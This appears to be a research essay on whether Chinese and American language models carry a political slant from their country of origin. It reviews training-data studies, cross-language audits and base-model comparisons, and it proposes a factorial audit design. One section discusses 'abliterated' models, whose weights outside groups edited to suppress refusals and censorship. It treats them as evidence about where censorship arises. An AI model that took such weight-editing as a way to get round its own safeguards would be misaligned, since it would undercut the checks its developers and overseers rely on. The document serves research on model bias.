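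About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese pages matched, or 1.64%. Among pages that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. The paper reports that the matching pages outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this compares copied passages anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

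In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted state media by web address instead. They searched FineWeb, another open collection, for pages from state-owned or state-funded outlets and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. These outlets supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages. That is compatible with the 1.64%, because only 12% of the pages that Waight and colleagues matched came from a known government or news site. Most of the scripted text reaches the collection through other websites, so a developer couldn't remove it by blocking a list of state outlets.

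State media's share is much higher in languages with little text online. State media make up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and more than half of these state media pages come from outlets under government editorial control. Developers in any country who want their models to write Uyghur will probably train them on a good deal of this text.

State media are also a small part of the English pages, between 0.2% and 0.6% per crawl. But within that part, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent outlets that now block web crawlers. They applied the 2025 ratings of editorial control to all years, and under those ratings the agency behind Voice of America is classed as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

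Finding text in an open collection doesn't prove that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on it, so in their second study Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised it. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages, gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words, and counted how often the models nearly reproduced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary ones, even though web data suggest the state phrases were harder to guess. In a sample of CulturaX, only 6% of the state phrases had a single possible ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary phrases.

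### Adding state media to a model

The third study is the only one of the six that changed a model's training. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, which had seen very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
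- random web pages without state-coordinated text

All versions, including a baseline without extra Chinese text, then received the same short post-training on about 6,700 mostly English instructions. GPT-4o judged whether each version's answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the country than the baseline's.

Training on only 6,400 scripted articles made the answers in Chinese more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had a weaker effect in the same direction. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version without extra text and the version trained on 64,000 web pages both answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The effect also appeared in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with Simplified Chinese, and more weakly in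 English.

Since the versions differed only in the added text, the text must have caused the difference. The size of the effect in a commercial model is less clear, because the added articles came at the end of pretraining, and models tend to retain late material better. A commercial developer mixes such articles with trillions of words of other text and does far more post-training. Waight and colleagues found that the effect shrank when they translated the post-training instructions into Chinese, so post-training can weaken what a model picked up earlier. Repeating the main experiment with Llama 3.1 led to the same conclusions.

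### Chinese prompts and press freedom

The fourth study put questions about political leaders and institutions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine raters compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from. They rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The effect was larger in the more capable models. When a model judged the answers instead, the rate was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, compared with 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern using 952 questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

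These audits show that asking in Chinese causes more favourable answers, but they don't show that state media are the reason. The user's likely location and the conventions of written Chinese could have the same effect. Even the random web pages in the third study made Llama more favourable to China.

The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, such as Denmark, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. Four GPT and Claude models answered about 134 questions on each country, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its national language tended to favour its government, compared with the answers in English. In the countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little between the two languages or were slightly more favourable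 in English.

This result is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom often also have less text online, and a model that is weak in Tajik might give blander, more polite answers than it gives in Danish. As a placebo comparison, Waight and colleagues asked about the United States in the same languages and generally didn't find the pattern. General politeness is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the languages of the less free countries also produced somewhat warmer answers about China.

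*Cross-National Audit*, the study's companion website, repeats the comparison with newer models, and the relationship with press freedom still holds. Unlike the original study, it leaves out refused questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so DeepSeek's result is based on a more selective set.

None of these language comparisons can measure an origin imprint, but the *Nature* paper also includes one comparison between developers. DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions, in both languages. GPT-4o also judged the answers, which is not ideal, but it is hard to attribute so large a gap to the judge. Text that both models trained on can't explain the gap. DeepSeek may have used more Chinese text than OpenAI did, or post-trained its model differently.

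### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent tried to separate those two possibilities. They chose seven families of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, whose developers had published both the base and post-trained versions. Four are Chinese (Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4), two are American (Llama 3 and Gemma 4), and one is French (Mistral).

The researchers wrote 79 short descriptions of conflicts between two unnamed countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down. A blames a navigation error, while B says the flight was deliberate. The researchers filled in the names with 28 pairs of countries. They wrote some versions with the aggressor as country A and others with the defender as country A, and they averaged over both orders of the names.

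For every conflict, each model had to say which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. As with reverse-keyed items, a model with a real preference should name a different country each time.

The researchers did not let the models write an answer. They read off the probabilities that the model gave to the two answer letters and calculated the log-odds:

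$$\log P(\text{China}) - \log P(\text{other country})$$

The scores are log-odds of picking China, so zero means no preference. In English, Qwen's base model scored −0.15 and its post-trained model +2.91. Raising $e$ to each score gives the odds. The base model's odds were $e^{-0.15} = 0.86$ to 1, or a 46% chance, and the post-trained model's were $e^{2.91} = 18$ to 1, or 95%.

For the main results, the researchers kept only the 31 of 79 conflicts where the two questions gave opposite results in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language. A looser threshold of 50% kept 75 conflicts and did not change the direction of the results. However, the filter is a weak test of the base models. If the post-trained models always gave consistent answers and the base models answered at random, the average conflict would still reach 75% and pass.

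| Chinese model | Base | Post-trained | Post-trained, after writing a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.38 |

The three Western models all became less favourable to China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. After post-training, Llama scored −0.96, Gemma −1.01 and Mistral −2.77.

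Qwen's preference did not depend on facts about real countries. Among invented country names, Qwen was most favourable to "Zhaodong" (+0.88) and least favourable to "Bretherland" (−1.03). An instruction to be neutral in the system prompt reduced Qwen's preference for China on the first question from +3.09 to +1.37 but did not remove it. Qwen favoured China strongly against Japan and the United States (both above +4) and much less against Indonesia (+0.78).

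Qwen leaned toward China as much in disputes about trade or sea borders as in those about sovereignty or nuclear weapons. This fits poorly with the idea that Chinese developers change only what their models say on restricted topics. It also conflicts with the results of PowerBench, in which Chinese models did not favour China's side. The test of Qwen deliberately leaves out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, so it can't show whether the preference would be stronger on those topics.

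Mistral favoured France only in French. Its English score is doubtful because the model put 9% of its probability on the two answer letters, compared with about 60% in French.

### Does the evidence support the title?

Six of the seven models, all but Yi, moved toward their developer's region. If each model had moved at random, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032.

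Two of the six shifts, GLM's and Mistral's, start from the base models with doubtful scores. Without those two families, the count is four out of five (p = 0.375). Bladon and Bent disclose these problems. They also corrected for Yi's tendency to start answers with a bracket, although without the correction Yi would have appeared to move toward China as well.

Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China, but the Chinese models could still show an origin imprint by scoring higher than the Western ones. After post-training, all four Chinese models scored higher than all three Western ones, which would happen by chance once in 35 times if country had no effect. Before post-training, the models from both groups, except GLM, were in the same narrow range, from −0.73 to −0.15. I would put more weight on this comparison than on the count of six out of seven if it didn't depend on the answer format. When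 the models wrote a reason before choosing, GLM fell well below Llama (−2.47 against −0.52).

Qwen's results also changed when it wrote a reason. Its written choices were split almost evenly between China and the other country because it tended to pick whichever country was option B. The preference for China remained in the probabilities (+0.84) but was barely noticeable in the chosen answers.

The larger problem is that a forced choice may not show what a base model has learned. The model may treat the question as an exam exercise and split its probability evenly, whatever it has learned about China. A preference that appears after post-training could then be new, or it could have existed already and only become measurable. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't rule out the second possibility. They point out that Qwen's base model followed the format, giving 99.8% of its probability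 to the two answer letters. But a model can do that without using what it has learned about the countries.

The models are also small, and larger ones may behave differently. Claude translated the conflicts into Chinese and French, which weakens the comparisons between languages but doesn't affect the English scores in the table.

### Edited versions of Chinese models

Besides the retrained variants of DeepSeek-R1, Lin describes versions in which outside groups edited or removed the weights most associated with censorship. These edited versions are better evidence of where the censorship comes from than the retrained ones, because editing adds no new facts. If an edited model can describe what happened in June 1989, the information was already in its weights, and a later stage of training had probably suppressed it.

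Other evidence on refusals points to post-training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* notes that R1's censorship carries over to models distilled from it, so a model can learn to censor from another model's answers. Pan and Xu's finding that Chinese models also refuse in English is hard to explain by Chinese training text alone. *R1dacted* found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 sensitive prompts used to study R1. Alibaba and R1's developer, DeepSeek, work under the same law, so the difference probably reflects the companies' own choices. However, the count covers only clear refusals, and QwQ may have given slanted answers instead.

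Slant seems harder to remove than refusals. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) examined "abliterated" models, which hobbyists have edited to suppress refusals. The edited models stopped refusing, but their answers about Taiwan still depended on whether the question was written in Simplified or Traditional characters. The paper also cites a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed all ten first-stage questions in Traditional characters but only one in Simplified.

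The remaining slant could come from pretraining, since most text in Simplified characters is from mainland China. But abliteration targets refusals, so it would also leave in place any slant that the developer added separately in post-training.

### How far the two studies conflict

The two findings are mostly compatible because they concern different gaps. Waight and colleagues mainly explain why the same model is more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Bladon and Bent mainly explain why models from different countries differ when the language is the same. Training text could cause the first gap and post-training the second.

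Each paper also contains some support for the other's conclusion. The base models Bladon and Bent tested already leaned further toward China in Chinese than in English, and in the *Nature* paper DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o differed greatly from each other within each language.

The two papers conflict if "Not the Data" means that pretraining has no effect on an assistant's political answers. In the Llama 2 experiment, every version had the same post-training, but their answers still differed because they had been trained on different text beforehand. Waight and colleagues tested these models only after post-training, so a forced choice between the raw base models might have shown no difference.

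The choice of questions may also matter. Waight and colleagues asked about Chinese leaders and institutions, and scripted news is full of praise for both. Bladon and Bent asked about imaginary aircraft in foreign airspace, which scripted news covers much less, so they may have tested a topic where training text has the least influence.

### An experiment that could decide

A researcher could settle much of this by combining each country's base models with each country's post-training. Let $Y(d, t)$ be the average score of models with pretraining from country $d$ and post-training from country $t$. The gap between ordinary Chinese and American models then splits into two parts:

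$$\underbrace{Y(\text{CN}, \text{US}) - Y(\text{US}, \text{US})}_{\text{pretraining}} + \underbrace{Y(\text{CN}, \text{CN}) - Y(\text{CN}, \text{US})}_{\text{post-training}}$$

Suppose American models score 0 and Chinese models score 2 on favourability to China. If Chinese base models with American post-training score 0.2, post-training accounts for 1.8 of the 2 points. If they score 1.6, it accounts for only 0.4, even if all the base models looked neutral before post-training. Bladon and Bent never gave a Chinese base model another country's post-training, so their data fit both cases.

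Public data is enough to test the missing combination, $Y(\text{CN}, \text{US})$, a Chinese base model with American post-training. A university group could fine-tune the base models of Qwen, Yi, Llama and Gemma on the same public instruction dataset and compare the resulting assistants. Any remaining gap between the Chinese and American models must come from the base models. The test should include open questions about leaders and state-sensitive topics, in both Chinese and English. The reverse combination, an American base model with Chinese post-training, would show whether the effects of the base model and post-training interact, but Chinese developers rarely publish their post-training data.

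One weakness is that some published base models may already have been trained on post-training data, as GLM's seems to have been. A developer could avoid this by publishing the model after every stage of training, as the American Allen Institute for AI does with its OLMo models. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used these versions to trace a preference for harmless options in OLMo 3.1. In plain-text prompts, the preference stayed flat while the model learned from example replies, then jumped when it learned from pairs of better and worse replies. A related model went through the same stages without developing the preference. Its pairs differed in the quality of their reasoning rather than in the assistant's conduct, so the content of the training data probably mattered more than the method.

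Other biases may arise at other stages of training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the overall stereotype score of a small OLMo 2 model stayed between 0.591 and 0.599 throughout the later stages of post-training. Neither study measured attitudes to countries, and OLMo is American, so a similar series of checkpoints from a Chinese developer would be more useful here.

Reading a model's internal activity could help researchers study base models that don't answer questions properly. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a reference model to imitate another model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. For Qwen2.5, this ranked prompts related to political censorship far higher than chance would (0.54 against 0.16, where 1 is a perfect ranking), although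 only two of the 518 groups of prompts were relevant. The method doesn't require the model to answer, so researchers could apply it to both a base model and its post-trained version. It would show where the two versions process a topic differently, but not which side either favours.

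## A study design that separates imprint from artefact

An auditor can measure an origin imprint without knowing which stage of training produced it. The audit only has to rule out translation, response style, refusals and the judge as causes of the gap. None of the audits described so far does all of this. Guey and colleagues come closest, but they used only one pair of claims per topic and roughly one model per developer.

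### Building the audit

A factorial design tests every combination of the factors it varies, which here are the developer's country, the prompt language and the country a claim is about. If Chinese models answered only Chinese-language questions about China, nobody could tell which factor had influenced their answers.

The auditor starts with claims that could be made about any country, such as "The Chinese government's response to Covid-19 did more good than harm", and then replaces "Chinese" with "American". *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* did something similar when it reran its scenarios with the countries substituted. Some state-sensitive topics, such as Tiananmen, have no American counterpart, so they belong in a separate set with its own results.

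Every claim also appears in reverse ("more harm than good"), so that any tendency to agree cancels out. Half of the claims are originally written in Chinese and half in English, and two translators independently translate each one into the other language. Amayuelas and colleagues, who had a language model translate their prompts once per language, acknowledge that they would need a second, independent translation to separate the effect of language from that of wording.

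With a fixed number of queries, varying the wording is more useful than repeating the same prompt. In the same study, 88% of all variation was between the ten prompts used for the same model, language and topic. Removing the randomness from the models' answers hardly changed that share, so the differences between prompts came from the wording.

The auditor records refusals as a separate outcome and calculates bounds for the missing answers. At least one judge model from each country scores every reply without knowing which model wrote it. When Guey and colleagues had an American and a Chinese judge score the same 1,505 free-text replies, the two agreed on 97.9% of them. The judges mostly had to sort those replies into agreement and disagreement, and their scores might match less often on essays about Xinjiang.

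Judge models from different countries can still make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judge models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones. The study therefore also needs human raters, who should come from both countries too. Lim and Röttger chose their judge model by comparing six candidates with human labels on 500 texts, but their annotators were students from Singapore and mainland China, and none were American.

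Suppose the auditor tests one model from each of twelve developers on 40 claims about each of four countries, including two neutral countries. Testing each claim in both directions, in three texts (the original and two translations) and with ten wordings of the surrounding prompt, produces 115,200 replies. Lim and Röttger collected 144,000 from four models, so collecting this many is feasible.

### The regression

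Let $Y$ be how favourable an answer is to the country that the claim is about, averaged over the two directions. The regression is

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_O O + \beta_T T + \beta_L L + \beta_{OT}\,OT + \beta_{OL}\,OL + \beta_{TL}\,TL + \beta_{OTL}\,OTL + u + \varepsilon$$

$O$ is +½ for a Chinese developer and −½ for an American one. $T$ is +½ for a claim about China and −½ for one about the United States, and $L$ is +½ for a Chinese prompt and −½ for an English one. Claims about neutral countries go into a separate regression.

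The main estimate is $\beta_{OT}$, the origin × topic term. It is positive if Chinese models favour China over the United States more than American models do. $\beta_O$ only shows whether Chinese models are more favourable than American models to both countries, which could just reflect tone.

The term $u$ collects the random effects, which allow for differences between the particular developers, models and items in the study:

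$$u = (a_d + a'_d\,T) + (b_m + b'_m\,T) + (c_i + c'_i\,O)$$

The subscript $d$ is the developer, $m$ the model and $i$ the item. The terms $a_d$, $b_m$ and $c_i$ let some developers, models and items score higher in general. The terms with a prime matter more for $\beta_{OT}$. The term $a'_d$ lets two Chinese companies differ in how they treat claims about China. Without it, the calculation would treat Alibaba and Baidu as interchangeable and understate the uncertainty in $\beta_{OT}$. The term $c'_i$ lets some claims divide Chinese and American models more than others, as the treatment of Uyghurs did in Lim and Röttger's data.

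The auditor can separate $a_d$ from $b_m$ only if some developers have two or more models. To check the two translations, the auditor fits the regression separately for each and compares the values of $\beta_{OT}$.

### Two subtractions

Lim and Röttger report enough results to calculate the origin × topic term by hand. The figures below are percentages of texts that were purely positive about an issue, averaged over two models per country.

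| Prompt language | Models | China issues | US issues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Chinese | 8.6 | 5.1 | +3.5 |
| English | American | 6.5 | 10.45 | −3.95 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 29.85 | 10.15 | +19.7 |
| Chinese | American | 19.4 | 17.15 | +2.25 |

The difference of differences is

$$\text{English: } 3.5 - (-3.95) = 7.45 \qquad \text{Chinese: } 19.7 - 2.25 = 17.45$$

In the regression, $\beta_{OT}$ would be the average of the two, 12.45, and $\beta_{OTL}$ would be the gap between them, 10.

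Subtracting a model's scores on US issues from its scores on China issues removes its general tendency to write positively, since a model that scores 5 points higher on everything has the same difference. Subtracting the American models' difference from the Chinese models' then removes whatever affects both groups equally, such as an issue that is hard to praise or a flattering translation.

The calculation doesn't remove effects specific to one group of models on one set of issues, and these need not come from loyalty to a country. The main problem is that the two sets don't match. The China issues come from American news and the US issues from Chinese news, so the China set includes cyber-espionage and the US set includes gun violence. If Chinese models were more tolerant of surveillance by any government, and surveillance came up more often in the China set, the calculation would show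 an apparent preference for China.

The US set also includes an item on cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and a positive text about that cooperation does not praise the United States. If Chinese models write more positively about it, the item makes the contrast too small. Matched claims would avoid both problems.

The result also doesn't show which group is slanted. In English, the Chinese models were 2.1 points more positive than the American ones about China issues and 5.35 points less positive about US issues, so most of the 7.45-point difference came from how the models wrote about the United States. In Chinese, the differences were 10.45 points on China issues and 7.0 points on US issues.

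A language effect that all models share cancels out, so origin made 10 points more difference with Chinese prompts (17.45) than with English ones (7.45). Part of this gap may arise because purely positive texts were rarer in English, which left the percentages less room to differ. The odds ratio is almost the same in both languages, at 2.9 in English and 3.2 in Chinese.

But purely positive texts are only part of the data. Repeating the calculation with the ratio of positive to negative texts, counting both "only" and "mostly", gives 3.2 in English and 11.8 in Chinese. The stronger effect of origin in Chinese is therefore not just a matter of scale. Its size does depend on which answers the auditor counts, so an auditor should choose the outcome before seeing the data.

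### Why developers are the sample

Lim and Röttger tested four models, each from a different developer, so the study has four independent measurements of how a company's model treats China issues compared with US issues. In English, the measurements are +4.8 points for DeepSeek, +2.2 for Alibaba's Qwen, −3.7 for Meta's Llama and −4.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

A permutation test measures how unusual this pattern would be if country made no difference. In that case, any two of the four developers could equally well have been labelled "Chinese". There are six ways to choose two developers from four, and they give differences of 7.45, 1.55, 1.05, −1.05, −1.55 and −7.45. The real labels give the largest difference, which would happen by chance one time in six. With two developers per country, the one-sided p-value cannot be lower than 1/6, however many prompts the study uses.

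With $n$ developers per country, the smallest possible value is

$$p_{\min} = 1 \Big/ \binom{2n}{n}$$

| Developers per country | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest one-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.001 |

A study reaches this minimum only if every Chinese developer scores above every American one, or the reverse. With three developers per country, any overlap between the two groups raises p above 0.05. Six per country would be safer and looks feasible, since the audits in the earlier sections include models from six Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance) and six American ones (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Allen Institute for AI).

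More prompts cannot replace developers because they only reduce one kind of error. Let $\tau$ be the spread of the true contrasts among developers from the same country, $\sigma$ the noise in one matched pair of prompts, and $R$ the number of pairs per developer. The standard error of the difference between countries is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{R}\right)}$$

If $\tau$ is 5 points and $\sigma$ is 40, four developers with 10,000 pairs each give a standard error of 5.0. Twelve developers with 100 pairs each give a standard error of 3.7, using 1,200 pairs in total instead of 40,000.

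Treating every answer as an independent observation, when many come from the same model, can make a result look far more certain than it is. Guey and colleagues tested whether the gap between Chinese and American models depends on the topic. When they counted every answer as an observation, p was about $10^{-146}$. When they instead used one number per model, its average on three sovereignty topics minus its average on two economic ones, p was 0.02. They rightly rely on the second result, although they chose those topics from the extremes of a pattern they had already found. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that standard errors that ignore such grouping can be too small by a factor of three or more.

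A large comparison group doesn't help much either. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated studies that compared a few units with 100 others when there was no real effect. A conventional test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 35% of the time with two units in the small group and 15% with five. Comparing two Chinese models with a hundred from other countries would be a similar case.

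Adding more models from the same developer contributes little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are more alike when they share a developer or base architecture. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that handle images and text, the correlation between two models' accuracy across questions was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families.

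The 0.53 cancels in a comparison between families because all of them share it. That leaves 0.47 of each model's variance, of which 0.14 is common to its family. Five models from one family are then worth

$$\frac{0.47}{0.14 + 0.33/5} \approx 2.3$$

independent models, and even a thousand would be worth no more than 3.4. The evidence isn't unanimous, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no distinguishable difference between related and unrelated models on estimation questions. All three studies concern right and wrong answers. On Taiwan, where a company may have a policy, its models are probably more alike.

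### Placebo comparisons

*Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) describes a placebo test as a check for an association that should be absent if a study's assumptions hold. One of its examples is a study of whether Russian television news influenced Ukrainian voters. Areas with a stronger news signal voted more for pro-Russian parties, but they may always have been friendlier to Russia. The researchers also looked at the signal for Russian sports channels, which should not change votes, and found no such relationship.

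A useful placebo removes the effect under study and keeps the suspected flaw. Four kinds suit an audit of origin.

Testing in an unrelated language shows whether a larger contrast is specific to Chinese. If an auditor repeated Lim and Röttger's test in Portuguese, a result near 17 points would mean that switching away from English was enough to widen the contrast, while a result near 7 would point to something about Chinese.

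A study can use neutral countries as controls, either in the claims or as the developers' home countries. Chinese and American models should not differ much in whether they prefer Uruguay to Botswana, and PowerBench swapped in neutral countries on the same principle. French and Canadian models should likewise differ little in whether they prefer China to the United States. Barmettler tested French and Canadian models, but from only one developer in each country.

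A more practical placebo divides developers from the same country into two groups. Six Chinese developers can form two groups of three in ten ways, and the developers' country can't explain any of the ten contrasts. These contrasts show how much groups of companies differ for other reasons. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, for example, Alibaba's and Baidu's models were at opposite ends of the Chinese range. Smaller groups produce noisier contrasts, so this placebo sets a strict standard for the comparison between countries.

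Non-political requests test whether familiarity explains a contrast. A Chinese model may write more warmly about Sichuan cooking than about barbecue because its training data included more about Sichuan cooking. If the contrast is as large for food and rivers as for government policy, politics is a poor explanation. The requests must be harmless. *Analysis of LLM Bias*, the audit by Huang and colleagues, covered sport and tourism, but its questions may not meet this condition because they came from stories on a platform that tracks online trolls.

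Passing a placebo test may mean very little. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the design is sound by

$$\frac{1 - p_0}{1 - p_1}$$

where $p_0$ is the chance that a sound design fails the test and $p_1$ the chance that a flawed one does. With $p_0 = 0.05$ and $p_1 = 0.9$, the odds rise by a factor of 9.5. With $p_1 = 0.1$, which is realistic for a handful of developers, they rise by a factor of 1.06. *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (2022) makes the same point about small placebo samples.

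An auditor should also test the difference between the political contrast and the placebo contrast, again with developers as the sample. It isn't enough that the political contrast is statistically significant and the placebo contrast isn't, because the two may be almost the same size.

### Reading the results

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The contrast has the same sign in both translations and with every judge, clearly exceeds the placebo contrasts, and its confidence interval excludes zero | Imprint |
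| The contrast disappears after averaging over both directions, in the second translation, or with another country's judge | Artefact, at least in part |
| The contrast is as large for non-political requests or between developers from the same country | Not evidence of a political imprint |
| The confidence interval includes zero and also contrasts large enough to matter | Undecided |
| The bounds for refusals allow either sign | Undecided about which side the models favour |
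| The whole interval lies within a margin that the auditor chose in advance | No imprint of a relevant size on these claims |

An audit's verdict can differ by language and topic. A higher refusal rate on state-sensitive topics can itself be an imprint, even when the models' positions are unknown.

"Undecided" and "no imprint" need separate rows because a small study can produce a non-significant result even when an imprint exists. Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, criticise the usual practice of presenting a non-significant result as reassurance. In an equivalence test, the researcher must show that the effect is smaller than a stated margin.

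In Guey and colleagues' audit, the scores of models from the same country had a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale from −2 to +2. With six developers per country and the same spread, a measured gap of zero between countries would rule out true gaps larger than about 0.33. That would exclude a gap like the 0.87 points they found, but the study could miss a gap of 0.2.

By these rules, Lim and Röttger's contrast is inconclusive. It suggests an imprint in both languages, but it is based on two developers per country, one translation and unmatched issues.

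### Objections

Companies aren't assigned to countries at random. Chinese developers share a market, a labour pool and a shortage of advanced chips as well as a government, and adding more Chinese developers to the study doesn't separate these influences. Lim and Röttger call their own claims about origin descriptive for a similar reason. Matching models on size, ability and release date can reduce the problem, and comparing small and large models from the same developer would show how much size matters. But comparing two countries can't show whether law, data or commercial choices produced an imprint. That would require developers from more countries, or the experiment that combines one country's base models with another's post-training.

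The subtraction may also remove part of the imprint the auditor is looking for, which is the design's most serious limitation. If Chinese developers trained their models to respect every government, the models would become more favourable to Beijing and Washington alike, and $\beta_{OT}$ would be zero. A zero therefore rules out favouritism toward the home country but not every imprint. The auditor should also report $\beta_O$ and the scores for neutral countries, although a difference that appears across all countries is harder to distinguish from tone or a scoring error.

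Whether developers are a sample at all is also debatable. Six Chinese companies may be most of those that matter, and an auditor chooses them deliberately. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats models as fixed because researchers usually don't want to generalise to a population of models. That is the right choice for a buyer deciding between Qwen and Llama, who can learn a lot by giving many prompts to just those two. But the origin imprint is defined as an average over the companies that might have built the model in each country. Estimating it means inferring what another Chinese company would have produced, and only differences between companies provide evidence about that.

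Finally, matched sentences are not equally true. The Chinese and American governments responded differently to Covid-19, so a perfectly accurate model could rate them differently. This difference cancels when the two groups of models are compared, as long as all the models have the same factual information. It does not cancel if Chinese models have less information about Chinese failures, and on the definition used here that gap could itself be part of the imprint. Adding factual questions with documented answers would show how much of the contrast comes from missing information and how much from rating the same facts differently.
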